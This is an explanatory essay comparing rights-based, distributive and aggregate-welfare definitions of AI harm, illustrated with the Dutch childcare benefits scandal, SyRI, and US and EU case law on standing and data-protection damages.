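# What counts as AI harm: rights, fair distribution and total welfare

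## What are the three ways of defining AI harm?

An AI harm is, roughly, something bad that happens to people because someone built or used an AI system. For example, a tenant might lose a flat because a screening program confuses him with someone of the same name, or an attacker might use a chatbot's advice to shut down a hospital's computers. Governments, companies and researchers list such harms and rank them, since they can't address them all at once, and their rankings differ a good deal. They disagree partly about facts, such as how capable AI systems will become and how often they fail, and partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "harm".

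AI harm has three main definitions. Under the rights-based definition, a harm is a violation of an interest that a right protects and that someone has a duty to respect. Under the distributive definition, how bad a harm is depends on who bears it and how it changes people's relative or absolute position. Under the aggregate-welfare definition, a harm is a loss of well-being, and losses are added up across people, each weighted by its probability. All three definitions are older than AI, and each uses terms that need to be clarified first.

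### Hazard, risk, harm and wrong

A benefits agency might install software that compares claimants' reported earnings with other records and stops payment when the two disagree. The software saves public money, but because the other records contain mistakes, it also cuts off some poor people who are entitled to their payments.

The mistaken records are a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. This definition comes from safety engineering and is set out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an advanced AI system is safe. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Engineers define it this way, as do the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act. In the benefits case, the risk is the chance that a claimant loses her payments, combined with how badly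 the loss would hurt her. The harm is what she suffers if she does lose them, such as being unable to pay her rent. A wrong, by contrast, is a failure, without justification or excuse, to give a person what she has a right to.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), bases its definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss. For example, a mistake by benefits software is a hazard if a caseworker catches it before payday, and an incident if nobody does. The paper lists four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain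 legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The third differs in kind from the others because a violation can occur without any loss. If a claimant's payments stop unlawfully and resume before she notices, she has perhaps lost nothing, but somebody may still have violated her rights.

A person can be harmed without being wronged, or wronged without being harmed. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* points out that a lover who leaves can upend someone's life without doing them an injustice. Lawyers recognise loss without legal wrong and legal wrong without loss, a distinction that Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024) apply to the concept of damage in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*.

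Defining risk as the probability and severity of harm leaves harm itself undefined. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern counted more than 29 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and noted that stakeholders had asked the Commission to define the term. The meaning of "systemic" risk also varies. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, while in the AI Act it means risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. These definitions determine what a developer has to assess, which is why people quarrelled over the EU's code of practice for such models.

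### Worse off, or wronged?

Most philosophers start from the comparative account of harm, which says that an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh calls such accounts dominant but criticizes them. They suit computer scientists because they allow harm to be calculated by subtraction. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson compare how well off the person is with how well off she would have been under some default action.

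How much harm an action does then depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues discuss an example from Richens and colleagues, in which a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, but doctors prefer the first treatment because it never kills. Richens and colleagues measure harm against no treatment, so the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10 per cent of patients, those it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues define harm somewhat differently and, for the same deaths, get 16 per cent for the first treatment and 20 per cent for the second. The 16 per cent are presumably the patients who die after the first treatment and whom the second would have cured, which is four-fifths of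 20 per cent.

The same choice comes up with companion chatbots. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares the user's situation with two baselines, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one, and counts it as harm if people are worse off overall than in at least one of them. A lonely user whose chatbot acts jealous and discourages other friendships may be better off than with no chatbot but worse off than with a more responsibly designed one.

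Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, based his account of harm on interests. A person has an interest in something when he gains or loses by what becomes of it. Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* defines harming someone in the legal sense as invading such an interest, which only human beings can do; an earthquake causes harm only in the ordinary sense. The interests he lists include "welfare interests", the things one needs whatever else one wants, such as health and financial sufficiency. Henberg's *Taming the Beast*, a review of Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others*, explains a further restriction, that the criminal law should concern itself only with setbacks to interests that are also wrongs.

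Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, sets out a fuller version from another of Feinberg's essays. Put simply, A harms B when:

1. A acts, or fails to act;
2. A intends the bad consequences for B, or is negligent or reckless about them;
3. A has no justification or excuse;
4. A's conduct causes an adverse effect on B's interests;
5. A's conduct violates B's right;
6. B's interests are in a worse state than if A had not acted that way.

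Feinberg's last condition is the same as the comparative account, so he keeps the comparison and adds other conditions that make the setback wrongful.

The two accounts disagree if the agency's software correctly detects that a claimant has been receiving the same allowance twice because of a clerical error, and stops the second payment. On the comparative account, the agency has harmed him because he is poorer than he would otherwise have been. On Feinberg's account it has not, because it acted with good reason and he had no right to the money.

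Perry thinks Feinberg is wrong to make fault or a violated right part of the definition of harm. These may be necessary before anyone deserves blame or owes compensation, but a person who damages another's interests harms him even without them. Writing fault into the definition would also rule out, without argument, strict liability, under which people pay for damage they caused without fault. Perry seems right about ordinary usage, but Feinberg wanted to know what the criminal law may forbid, and a narrow concept is acceptable for that purpose. It causes problems when others borrow it. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harms that forecasting can do, provisionally defines harm as "unjustly or wrongly setting back an interest" but leaves the meaning of "unjust" and "wrong" in forecasting to later research, so nobody can yet apply the definition to a hard case.

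The comparative account also has trouble with losses that would have happened anyway. Perry illustrates this with an old American lawsuit in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Whoever lit one of them left the owner no worse off than he would otherwise have been. By the same reasoning, if overworked clerks would have made the same mistakes by hand in the same week, the benefits software harmed nobody, which is hard to believe. Perry prefers to compare the victim's condition with what it was before. That comparison counts a claimant whose payments stop as harmed. But it shows no loss for a woman whose first application the software wrongly refuses, because she is no poorer than she was the day before.

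### The three conceptions as tests

Each of the three conceptions can serve as a test, provided an assessor has the right facts to put into it.

Under the rights test, an assessor must identify a right-holder, a protected interest and a duty-bearer, meaning the state, company or person that owes the duty matching the right. There is a harm if the duty-bearer has failed in that duty and so violated the interest. If any of the three is missing, there is no harm under this test, however much somebody has lost. The test resembles Feinberg's account, except that a violation can be enough without any further loss. No baseline is needed to show that the woman whose first application failed was harmed, because she had a right to the benefit.

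The distributive test requires knowing which people or groups lose, how well off they were beforehand, and how they compare with everyone else afterwards. Beckers and colleagues show why total harm is not enough with an example of two policies, each of which does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, while the other harms only poor African-Americans. The total harm is the same, but most people would judge the policies very differently. An assessor who knows how the harm is distributed still needs a rule about which distributions are worse.

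The welfare test needs the size, number and probability of losses. If person *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of suffering a loss of well-being *ℓ*ᵢ, the expected harm to *n* people is

*p*₁*ℓ*₁ + *p*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*ℓ*ₙ.

The total-welfare definition applies the comparative account to each person and adds up the losses. It assumes that equal losses count equally, no matter who bears them, and that someone can measure different people's losses on the same scale. To judge a whole policy, the assessor weighs its gains against the total losses.

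In the benefits example, the rights test counts each claimant who wrongly lost her payments as harmed by the agency. She is the right-holder, her interest is what Feinberg calls financial sufficiency, and the agency is the duty-bearer (the firm that sold the software may be another). The public savings don't affect whether the agency harmed her, though they may come up later if it tries to justify what it did. The man with the duplicate allowance has no complaint under this test.

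Under the distributive test, the main concern is that the people who lost out were already among the worst off, while the savings go to taxpayers at large. The same errors would be less bad if they were spread across the whole population, for instance in tax refunds. An assessor would also ask who manages to get a mistake reversed, because an appeal takes time, paperwork and often a working internet connection, and the people with the least of these are likely to stay cut off longest.

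The welfare test weighs the hunger, arrears and worry of everyone who loses money, including the man with the duplicate allowance, against whatever good the savings do. A given sum usually matters more to a poor household than to a comfortable one, so the losses may well exceed the gains even where the agency's accounts show a profit. But if the savings pay for a clinic that keeps many people alive, the system could be an improvement overall, even with the claimants' losses counted.

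Small changes to the story show further differences between the tests. If the savings double, only the result of the welfare test changes. If instead the agency promptly repays everybody with a little extra, the welfare loss shrinks to almost nothing and the gap between rich and poor closes again, but the agency has still violated the claimants' rights and owes them at least an acknowledgement. Or suppose parliament had abolished the benefit the year before, so nobody has a legal claim to the payments the software stops. A lawyer who looks only at domestic statute would then find no harm, though one who believes people have a human right to subsistence would find harm in the abolition. The poor are just as hungry, so the results of the distribution and welfare tests are much the same as before.

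### Who uses which test

Human-rights lawyers tend to use the rights test. Cocito and colleagues find that in the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the main measure of an AI problem is its effect on fundamental rights, and they complain that this narrows the range of concerns discussed. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning mostly look at how losses are distributed. Welfare economists add losses up, and so do longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter a great deal to what people should do now.

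The split is visible in how AI researchers divide their field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. They find that people in the field often reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Defining harm as a loss of total welfare explains part of this habit, because a small chance of a loss to billions of people can outweigh a guaranteed loss to thousands. It does not explain leaving out the smaller losses, which also count toward the total.

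These types are simplified, and people mix them. Lawyers also weigh costs. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project on the EU AI Act, considers the protection of fundamental rights alongside companies' legitimate purposes and the cost of regulation, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws partly on cost-benefit reasoning to decide how strict the Act's requirements should be. Economists can apply distributional weights, which make a dollar lost by a poor household count for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. Longtermists may accept rights, either for their own sake or as a safeguard. Bajgar and Horenovsky, cited in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), proposed negative human rights (rights against interference) as a basis for long-term AI safety.

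Surveys also mix the three conceptions of harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe each of 24 AI risks is, who is most vulnerable to it, and who is responsible for dealing with it. The answers provide some, but not all, of the information the three tests need. The experts rated the public and AI users as most vulnerable, but both groups include rich and poor people. They assigned the most responsibility to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI, which identifies likely duty-bearers but not the right at stake. The severity scale also combines different kinds of harm. Its top level covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to such things as privacy and democratic norms. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent would value a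 life at $100,000, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors may not match.

Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by severity on this scale, but eighth when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. The rankings may differ because the experts rated severity only within their own expertise but chose their top three from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues also say that the experts may care about things the scale does not fully capture.

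## How do human-rights lawyers identify and rank AI harms?

Human-rights lawyers look for harms by going through a list of rights. The core of the list is the International Bill of Human Rights, which consists of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two 1966 treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The rights in it include privacy, a fair trial, equality before the law, social security and an adequate standard of living. For each right, the lawyers ask whether an AI system could reduce somebody's ability to enjoy it and, if so, who has a duty to prevent that.

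Lawyers using the list also find violations that involve no injury or lost money. For example, a camera system that identifies everyone at a demonstration can frighten people out of using their right to assemble.

### What states and companies owe

A state that ratifies a human-rights treaty takes on three duties, as the United Nations explains in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012). It must respect rights by not interfering with them, protect people from interference by others, including companies, and fulfil rights by taking steps so that people can enjoy them. A government that stops benefits with faulty software fails to respect the right to social security. If it lets landlords use software that turns away ethnic minorities, it may fail to protect their rights. If it moves all benefit applications online without helping people who lack internet access, it arguably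 fails to fulfil a right.

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a state breaches its duty to protect if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies. The state is not responsible for everything a company does.

Companies have weaker human-rights duties than states. Human-rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies, so whether a victim can sue depends mostly on national law. Under the Guiding Principles, which are not binding in themselves, companies have a "responsibility" to respect rights even where local law does not require it. They should avoid infringing rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. Good works do not cancel this responsibility. A company that gives free tutoring software to poor schools has not made up for selling their pupils' data,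 though on the welfare test it might have.

### When may a state interfere with a right?

Some rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, are absolute, which means that no emergency or public benefit can justify violating them. An assessor who finds that an AI system contributes to torture or slavery therefore does not weigh that harm against the system's benefits. Most of the rights that AI systems commonly affect, such as privacy and free expression, are qualified, which means that a state may restrict them if it has a good enough reason.

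European courts decide whether a reason is good enough with a test of proportionality. The wording differs from court to court, but the test usually comes down to five questions:

1. Does the interference have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee it?
2. Does it pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
3. Does it actually help to achieve that aim?
4. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive work as well?
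5. Does it strike a fair balance between the aim and the burden on the people affected?

The interference is a violation if something less intrusive would be enough (the fourth question) or if the answer to any of the other questions is no.

In 2020 the District Court of The Hague applied the test to SyRI, a system that combined data from many Dutch public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. But the government would not disclose how the risk model worked, so nobody outside the government could check it. The court held that the law behind SyRI failed to strike a fair balance and violated the right to private life.

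The fifth question is much like weighing costs against benefits. An economist would also agree with the fourth, preferring a less intrusive system if it catches as much fraud. The legal and economic tests differ more on the first question. A court would have to reject a system that no clear law allowed, even if it saved a great deal of money and did little damage.

### Severity before probability

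Proportionality is of little help to a company that has found more problems than it can work on at once. Under a separate rule in the Guiding Principles, the company should start with the impacts that are most severe, or that would become impossible to put right if it delayed. The UN's guide adds that it should then move on to the next most severe, until it has dealt with them all.

Ranking harms is hard to reconcile with human-rights doctrine. Backer (2026), in a commentary on the Guiding Principles, describes the post-war view that all rights are universal and indivisible, so nobody can put one before another. The United Nations guide also says there is no hierarchy of rights, and ranks impacts instead. Free expression matters as much as health, but a particular leak of medical records may be worse than a particular deleted post. The ranking only sets the order in which a company addresses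 impacts, and the company remains accountable for those ranked lowest.

The severity of an impact depends on its scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how grave the impact is, and scope is how many people it affects. Irremediability is the extent to which those people cannot be restored to a position at least as good as before. Compensation reduces severity only to the extent that it restores them, so paying a bereaved family does little to make a death less severe. An impact can be severe on one of these three grounds alone.

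Ordinary risk management multiplies likelihood by impact, which can produce a different order. Suppose a software company has two problems. A security flaw has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the addresses of 200 people hiding from violent former partners, and a billing error has a 90 per cent chance of overcharging 10,000 customers, who can get their money back. On an impact scale from 1 to 10, the company gives the exposure a 10 and the overcharging a 2, so the billing error ranks first, with a score of 1.8 against 0.1.

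| Problem | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact | Order by multiplication | Order by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed addresses | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | Second | First |
| Overcharging | 0.90 | 2 | 1.8 | First | Second |

The two methods disagree partly because the scale stops at 10. If the company thought the exposure was 500 times as bad as the overcharging and scored it at 1,000, multiplication would give 10 and also rank the exposure first. But if the chance of exposure fell to one in a million, the methods would disagree again, because under the UN rule a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact less priority.

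Taken literally, this would require companies to work on the worst harm anyone could imagine (for an AI developer, perhaps human extinction) before any likely one. The United Nations guide is not quite consistent about probability. Under its definitions, probability can affect the order "in some circumstances", but a checklist near the end includes the question of whether a company treats severe potential impacts as a priority regardless of probability. Only the more moderate reading, in which probability sometimes counts, seems workable.

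There is also no rule for weighing scale against scope. If one system puts an innocent man in prison for a year and another leaks the email addresses of 50,000 people, both harms might be severe under the criteria, but the criteria don't determine which is worse. The guide recommends talking to the people affected, which should at least correct a company's mistakes about how bad an impact is for those people.

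### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked high-scoring claims by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. When officials found something wrong, even a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole year's allowance back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

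The model was only part of the cause. Many families came under suspicion through separate investigations of childcare agencies, and the demands for full repayment rested on a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

The duty-bearer is easy to identify because the tax authority is part of the state. The tax authority failed to respect the families' rights to social security and equal treatment. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority also fined it €2.75 million for handling nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

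The UN wrote its severity criteria for companies, but they also suit a public body. The scale of the harm was high, since some people lost their homes, jobs and relationships because of the debts. Poorer families had received larger allowances and so faced larger repayment demands. The scope was also large, since the scandal affected tens of thousands of families.

Irremediability is harder to judge. The state can cancel debts, and it offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, but it can't give anyone back the years spent in poverty or under suspicion. Child protection services also took more than a thousand children from affected families into care. Those removals might be the gravest harm if the scandal caused them, but Statistics Netherlands later found no sign that it had made them more likely.

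The damage also grew with time. If an official had corrected a wrong demand within a week, the harm to the family would have been brief. The United Nations guide says that delay can make an impact harder to remedy. For example, unfairly dismissed workers may move away to find other jobs before anyone can reinstate them. An assessor who studied the Dutch model in 2013 might have noted that a high score led only to a manual check, and rated the impact as minor. She would have needed to know what officials did after the check, and how rarely they admitted a mistake, to see the danger.

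### Three methods of assessment

Three recent methods try to make companies and public bodies look for such things before they do harm. In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which covers suppliers of data, hardware and money as well as the companies that develop AI systems and those that use them. It sets out human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for its effects on people's rights, in six steps:

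1. Adopt a policy on responsible conduct, put senior managers in charge of it, and communicate it to suppliers and customers.
2. Identify actual and potential harms, work out how the company is involved in each, and rank them.
3. Stop activities that cause or contribute to harm, and prevent or reduce future harm.
4. Track whether these measures work.
5. Tell the public, and the people affected, what the company has found and done.
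6. Provide a remedy for harm the company has caused or contributed to, or cooperate in providing one.

In the second step, the OECD uses the same three criteria of severity as the UN but, unlike the UN, ranks harms by severity and likelihood together. A company that faces one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but milder risk must show that it is monitoring both, then deal with whichever it considers more significant at the time. This avoids putting effort into remote risks, but it gives the company considerable freedom to postpone dealing with problems that are expensive to fix.

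A company's responsibility for addressing a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is only linked to it. In one of the OECD's examples, a warehouse company buys software that monitors workers' emails and moods, and uses it to get rid of people it believes are organising a union. The warehouse company causes the harm. The developer contributes to it, because it designed a product whose intended use was likely to do harm, left out safeguards, and sold it to a customer with a record of union-busting. Both should stop their part in the harm and help to remedy it. In another example, a company buys medical images to train a system that detects skin cancer, and the supplier's workers suffer mentally from labelling graphic pictures. The buyer is only linked to this harm, so it should press the supplier to change but need not provide the remedy itself. If it keeps buying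 and does nothing, it may become a contributor to the harm.

The second method, HUDERIA, comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. It assesses the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A Council of Europe committee adopted the method in November 2024, and member governments approved supporting tools in February 2026. DataGuidance, a legal information service, describes four elements. The assessor first gathers information about the system and its setting, and makes an initial judgement on whether AI is a suitable solution at all. The assessor then consults people whom the system may affect, assesses the risks and impacts, and draws up a plan to reduce them. Agence Europe reports that the plan for a biased recruitment system might include adjusting the algorithm or adding human control. Assessors repeat the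 process as the system or its surroundings change.

Because HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, an assessor can record damage that is hard to describe as a violation of any one person's rights, such as a loss of trust in elections. The Council of Europe (2024) describes HUDERIA as guidance without legal effect, so nobody has to use it.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III, including decisions on welfare benefits. Before first using such a system, the organisation must describe:

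- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they risk
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The organisation must then send the results to a supervisory authority. Article 27 contains no rule for ranking the harms and sets no level of risk at which the organisation must give up the system.

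Public bodies and companies were due to start these assessments on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They also made the assessment somewhat easier. If an organisation's data protection impact assessment already addresses some of the same points, the organisation may refer to it or copy in the relevant parts, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, calls these changes "greater allowances", which seems fair because the list of things to assess stays the same.

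Systems already in use by December 2027 are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a fraud-detection model next year could therefore run it for more than two years without an Article 27 assessment.

### Objections

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that campaigned for stronger guidance, is disappointed that the OECD's text does not list, with examples, the wide range of harms AI can do to people and the environment, or single out governments as users and possible misusers of AI. These omissions matter because assessors are likely to miss harms they have not been told to look for.

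The OECD says that many lists of AI risks already exist, that none is complete, and that each company has to find the risks in its own situation. The guidance also covers governments more than the complaint suggests. It lists policing, justice and border control among high-risk uses, and one of its examples of a harm with wide scope is a biased welfare system that cancels aid for thousands of families. But these examples are scattered, and the guidance doesn't discuss in any detail the case of a company that sells surveillance tools to a repressive government. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful, partly because it calls for consulting the people affected at every step.

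The law professor Margot Kaminski raises a deeper objection to treating AI harms as risks to manage. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that risk regulation carries assumptions from fields such as environmental law. Regulators who use it tend to assume that people will adopt a technology and that their task is to fix it. Risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count, and regulators tend to overlook other harms and the marginalised people who often suffer them. They can also present political choices as technical ones, and risk regulation usually does nothing to compensate the injured. All four points are awkward for a rights-based approach, since a right is supposed to protect a person even when her injury is hard to measure and the technology is useful to everyone else.

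HUDERIA begins with the question of whether to use AI at all, and the OECD tells companies to halt development and deployment when severe harm is occurring. The AI Act bans some uses outright, and since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawyers can assess the scale and irremediability of a harm without assigning numbers to them. The UN and the OECD also ask companies to provide a remedy.

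Kaminski's third point is harder to answer. Someone has to decide that a risk to other people's rights is low enough to accept, and in all three methods that person usually works for the organisation that wants to use the system. The OECD recommends publishing the criteria, which lets outsiders challenge them but gives outsiders no say in the decision. Her other points apply most strongly to Article 27, which does not require an organisation to consider doing without the system and provides for complaints but not compensation. Unfortunately, the methods that best address her points are voluntary.

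### Do assessments change what gets deployed?

There is little evidence either way, and it comes from older, narrower assessments because Article 27 does not yet apply and the OECD's guidance is less than a year old.

Google hired the consultancy BSR to assess how its tool for recognising celebrities in videos would affect human rights. In 2019, Google released the tool only to approved media customers and let celebrities opt out. This suggests that an early enough assessment can shape a product, but Google chose to commission this one and might have imposed similar limits anyway.

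South Wales Police carried out a data protection impact assessment before scanning crowds with live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a member of the public, sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found the assessment deficient because it had not properly dealt with the risks to people's rights. The court also found that the law left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police later resumed using the technology under revised rules.

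Organisations may also publish nothing. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and post the results. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit results from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking it.

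SyRI is the clearest case of a rights argument ending the use of a system. A court stopped it after campaigners sued.

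## When will a court recognise an AI harm, and what if no victim or culprit can be named?

The campaigners who stopped SyRI did not have to prove that the system had hurt anyone in particular, though many other courts would have required it. A court usually awards compensation only to someone with a cognizable harm, meaning a kind of injury the court accepts as grounds for a claim, and only against someone the law holds responsible. Some harms caused by AI systems fail one or both of these requirements.

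### Standing in US federal courts

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". Judges take this to mean that a claimant needs a personal stake in the dispute, which lawyers call standing. She must show that:

1. she has suffered an injury that is concrete, particular to her, and actual or imminent
2. the defendant probably caused it
3. a court order would probably remedy it

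An injury is particular if it affects the claimant personally, and concrete if it really exists. The difference between the two decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo ran a search engine that compiled profiles of people from many databases, and it marketed these profiles to employers, among others. Its profile of Thomas Robins described him as a married father in his fifties who had a job, a graduate degree and a fair amount of money. Robins said all of this was wrong and had hurt his search for work. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to keep consumer reports accurate. For a wilful violation, a consumer can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving what he lost.

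An appeals court let the case go ahead because Robins complained about his own rights and his own data. The Supreme Court sent the case back, saying this showed that his injury was particular to him but not that it was concrete. Congress can create a right and let people sue over it, but a claimant still needs a real injury. A wrong zip code, for example, would probably harm nobody by itself. The injury may be intangible, and judges decide whether it is real enough by considering what Congress thought and whether it resembles an injury that people could traditionally sue over. In 2017 the appeals court found that Robins's injury was concrete.

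The U.S. Supreme Court made the test stricter in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about software that flagged innocent people as possible terrorists. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, offered businesses an extra check of customers' names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it produced thousands of false matches. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of a false match, and his wife had to buy the car in her name. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with these alerts in their files, and won about $40 million for them in the lower courts.

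The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people could sue over the false alerts. TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses during the seven months that the case covered, and the majority thought this similar enough to defamation to let them sue. TransUnion had sent no such reports about the other 6,332 in that period. The majority compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer keeps in her desk drawer. At the lower court's rate of about $4,900 a person, the ruling cut the value of the case to roughly $9 million.

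The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion had put them at risk because it might have sent out their files at any time. The majority answered that an imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction (an order to stop), but that a risk alone does not justify damages. It gave the example of a woman who gets home safely ahead of a reckless driver and so has no reason to sue. There was also no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts, so many would have first learned of their injury when they were compensated for it.

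Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, came close to the rights-based conception of harm. He argued that courts had traditionally required proof of damage when a defendant broke a duty to the whole community, but not when the defendant broke a duty to a particular person, for instance by trespassing on their land. TransUnion had breached its duty of accuracy to each of the 8,185 consumers in the class. Thomas also noted that nearly a quarter of the class had their alerts sent out within seven months, and asked how high a risk would have to be to count as harm.

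The majority's position is closer to the comparative account, since it depends on what difference the violation made to the claimant. But it also relies on history, which allows claims for some injuries without measurable loss, such as intrusion into someone's private life, and can exclude real losses that have no historical equivalent. This historical test fits AI harms poorly, because AI can do things to people that nobody could do when judges developed the traditional claims. Hua (2026) makes a similar point about privacy statutes, which often protect people against new and somewhat ill-defined injuries.

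### Compensation under EU data protection law

The GDPR entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage". The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and sold the results for targeted advertising. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a certain party. The company did not share this inference with anyone, but he had not agreed to the use of his data and felt offended and exposed. He claimed €1,000 in compensation.

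The judges held that a claimant must show an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them, so, as in the United States, an infringement alone is not enough. But the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Like the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*, the man had an unwelcome label in a file that nobody outside the company had seen. He could still receive compensation if he proved that his upset amounted to damage. The Austrian courts had already ordered the company to stop processing his data.

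Later rulings have interpreted non-material damage fairly broadly. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that in September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that worry or anger can qualify if the claimant proves it. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) describes a case about music-streaming customers whose data appeared on the darknet, in which Germany's highest civil court repeated in November 2025 that merely losing control of one's data is damage. In March 2026, in *Brillen Rottler*, the Court of Justice held that non-material damage also includes uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data. The claimant must actually have suffered from the loss of control or the uncertainty, and any fear of misuse must be well founded.

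It is unclear how much this last condition requires. A company that uses someone's data unlawfully nearly always takes some control away from that person. If loss of control is damage, most infringements will involve damage, and the European test will be close to Thomas's. A German appeal court resisted this reading in March 2026, according to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026). It held that a man who received unwanted marketing had to show a concrete negative consequence, and that nobody loses control of data that are already public.

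### AI cases in 2025 and 2026

Federal courts had cited *TransUnion* more than 5,000 times by June 2026 (Caldwell and Batalden, 2026, *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On*). A month later, a judge in California applied it to Google's AI model Gemini. Two users complained that Google had switched Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could have learned about their health, money and work. Wen (2026), whose law firm defends technology companies, explains that the case, *Thele v. Google*, failed because the users did not say which of their data Gemini had accessed or used. The judge also refused an injunction because the users could remove the risk by turning the feature off, but she allowed them to amend their complaint.

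The ruling follows from *TransUnion*, but it puts users in a difficult position, because Google can find out what Gemini read much more easily than they can. Europeans can ask a company what it has done with their data, and if it wrongly refuses to answer, they can claim compensation under *Brillen Rottler* for any resulting damage.

Two similar cases failed for the same reason. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a Microsoft program that replays people's website visits. A year later, *Web Users Ask Judge To Reconsider Dismissal Of Class Action Suit* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a New York judge had dismissed a case against an AI-powered marketing platform that allegedly collected and sold people's email addresses and browser details. Claimants do better when outsiders have obtained their data. Another appeals court allowed two people to seek damages from an insurer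 after hackers stole their driver's licence numbers and the numbers appeared on the dark web. Mealey's reports that this ruling still stood in May 2026.

People who have lost money or a job because of an AI system should have less trouble with standing, because a financial loss is concrete. The test mainly excludes people whom a system has watched, profiled or put at risk without any visible result. Some of them can sue in state courts, which the federal rule does not bind. But the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) expects a recent Illinois Supreme Court ruling to make claims without a concrete injury harder to bring there too.

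### Harms without a claimant

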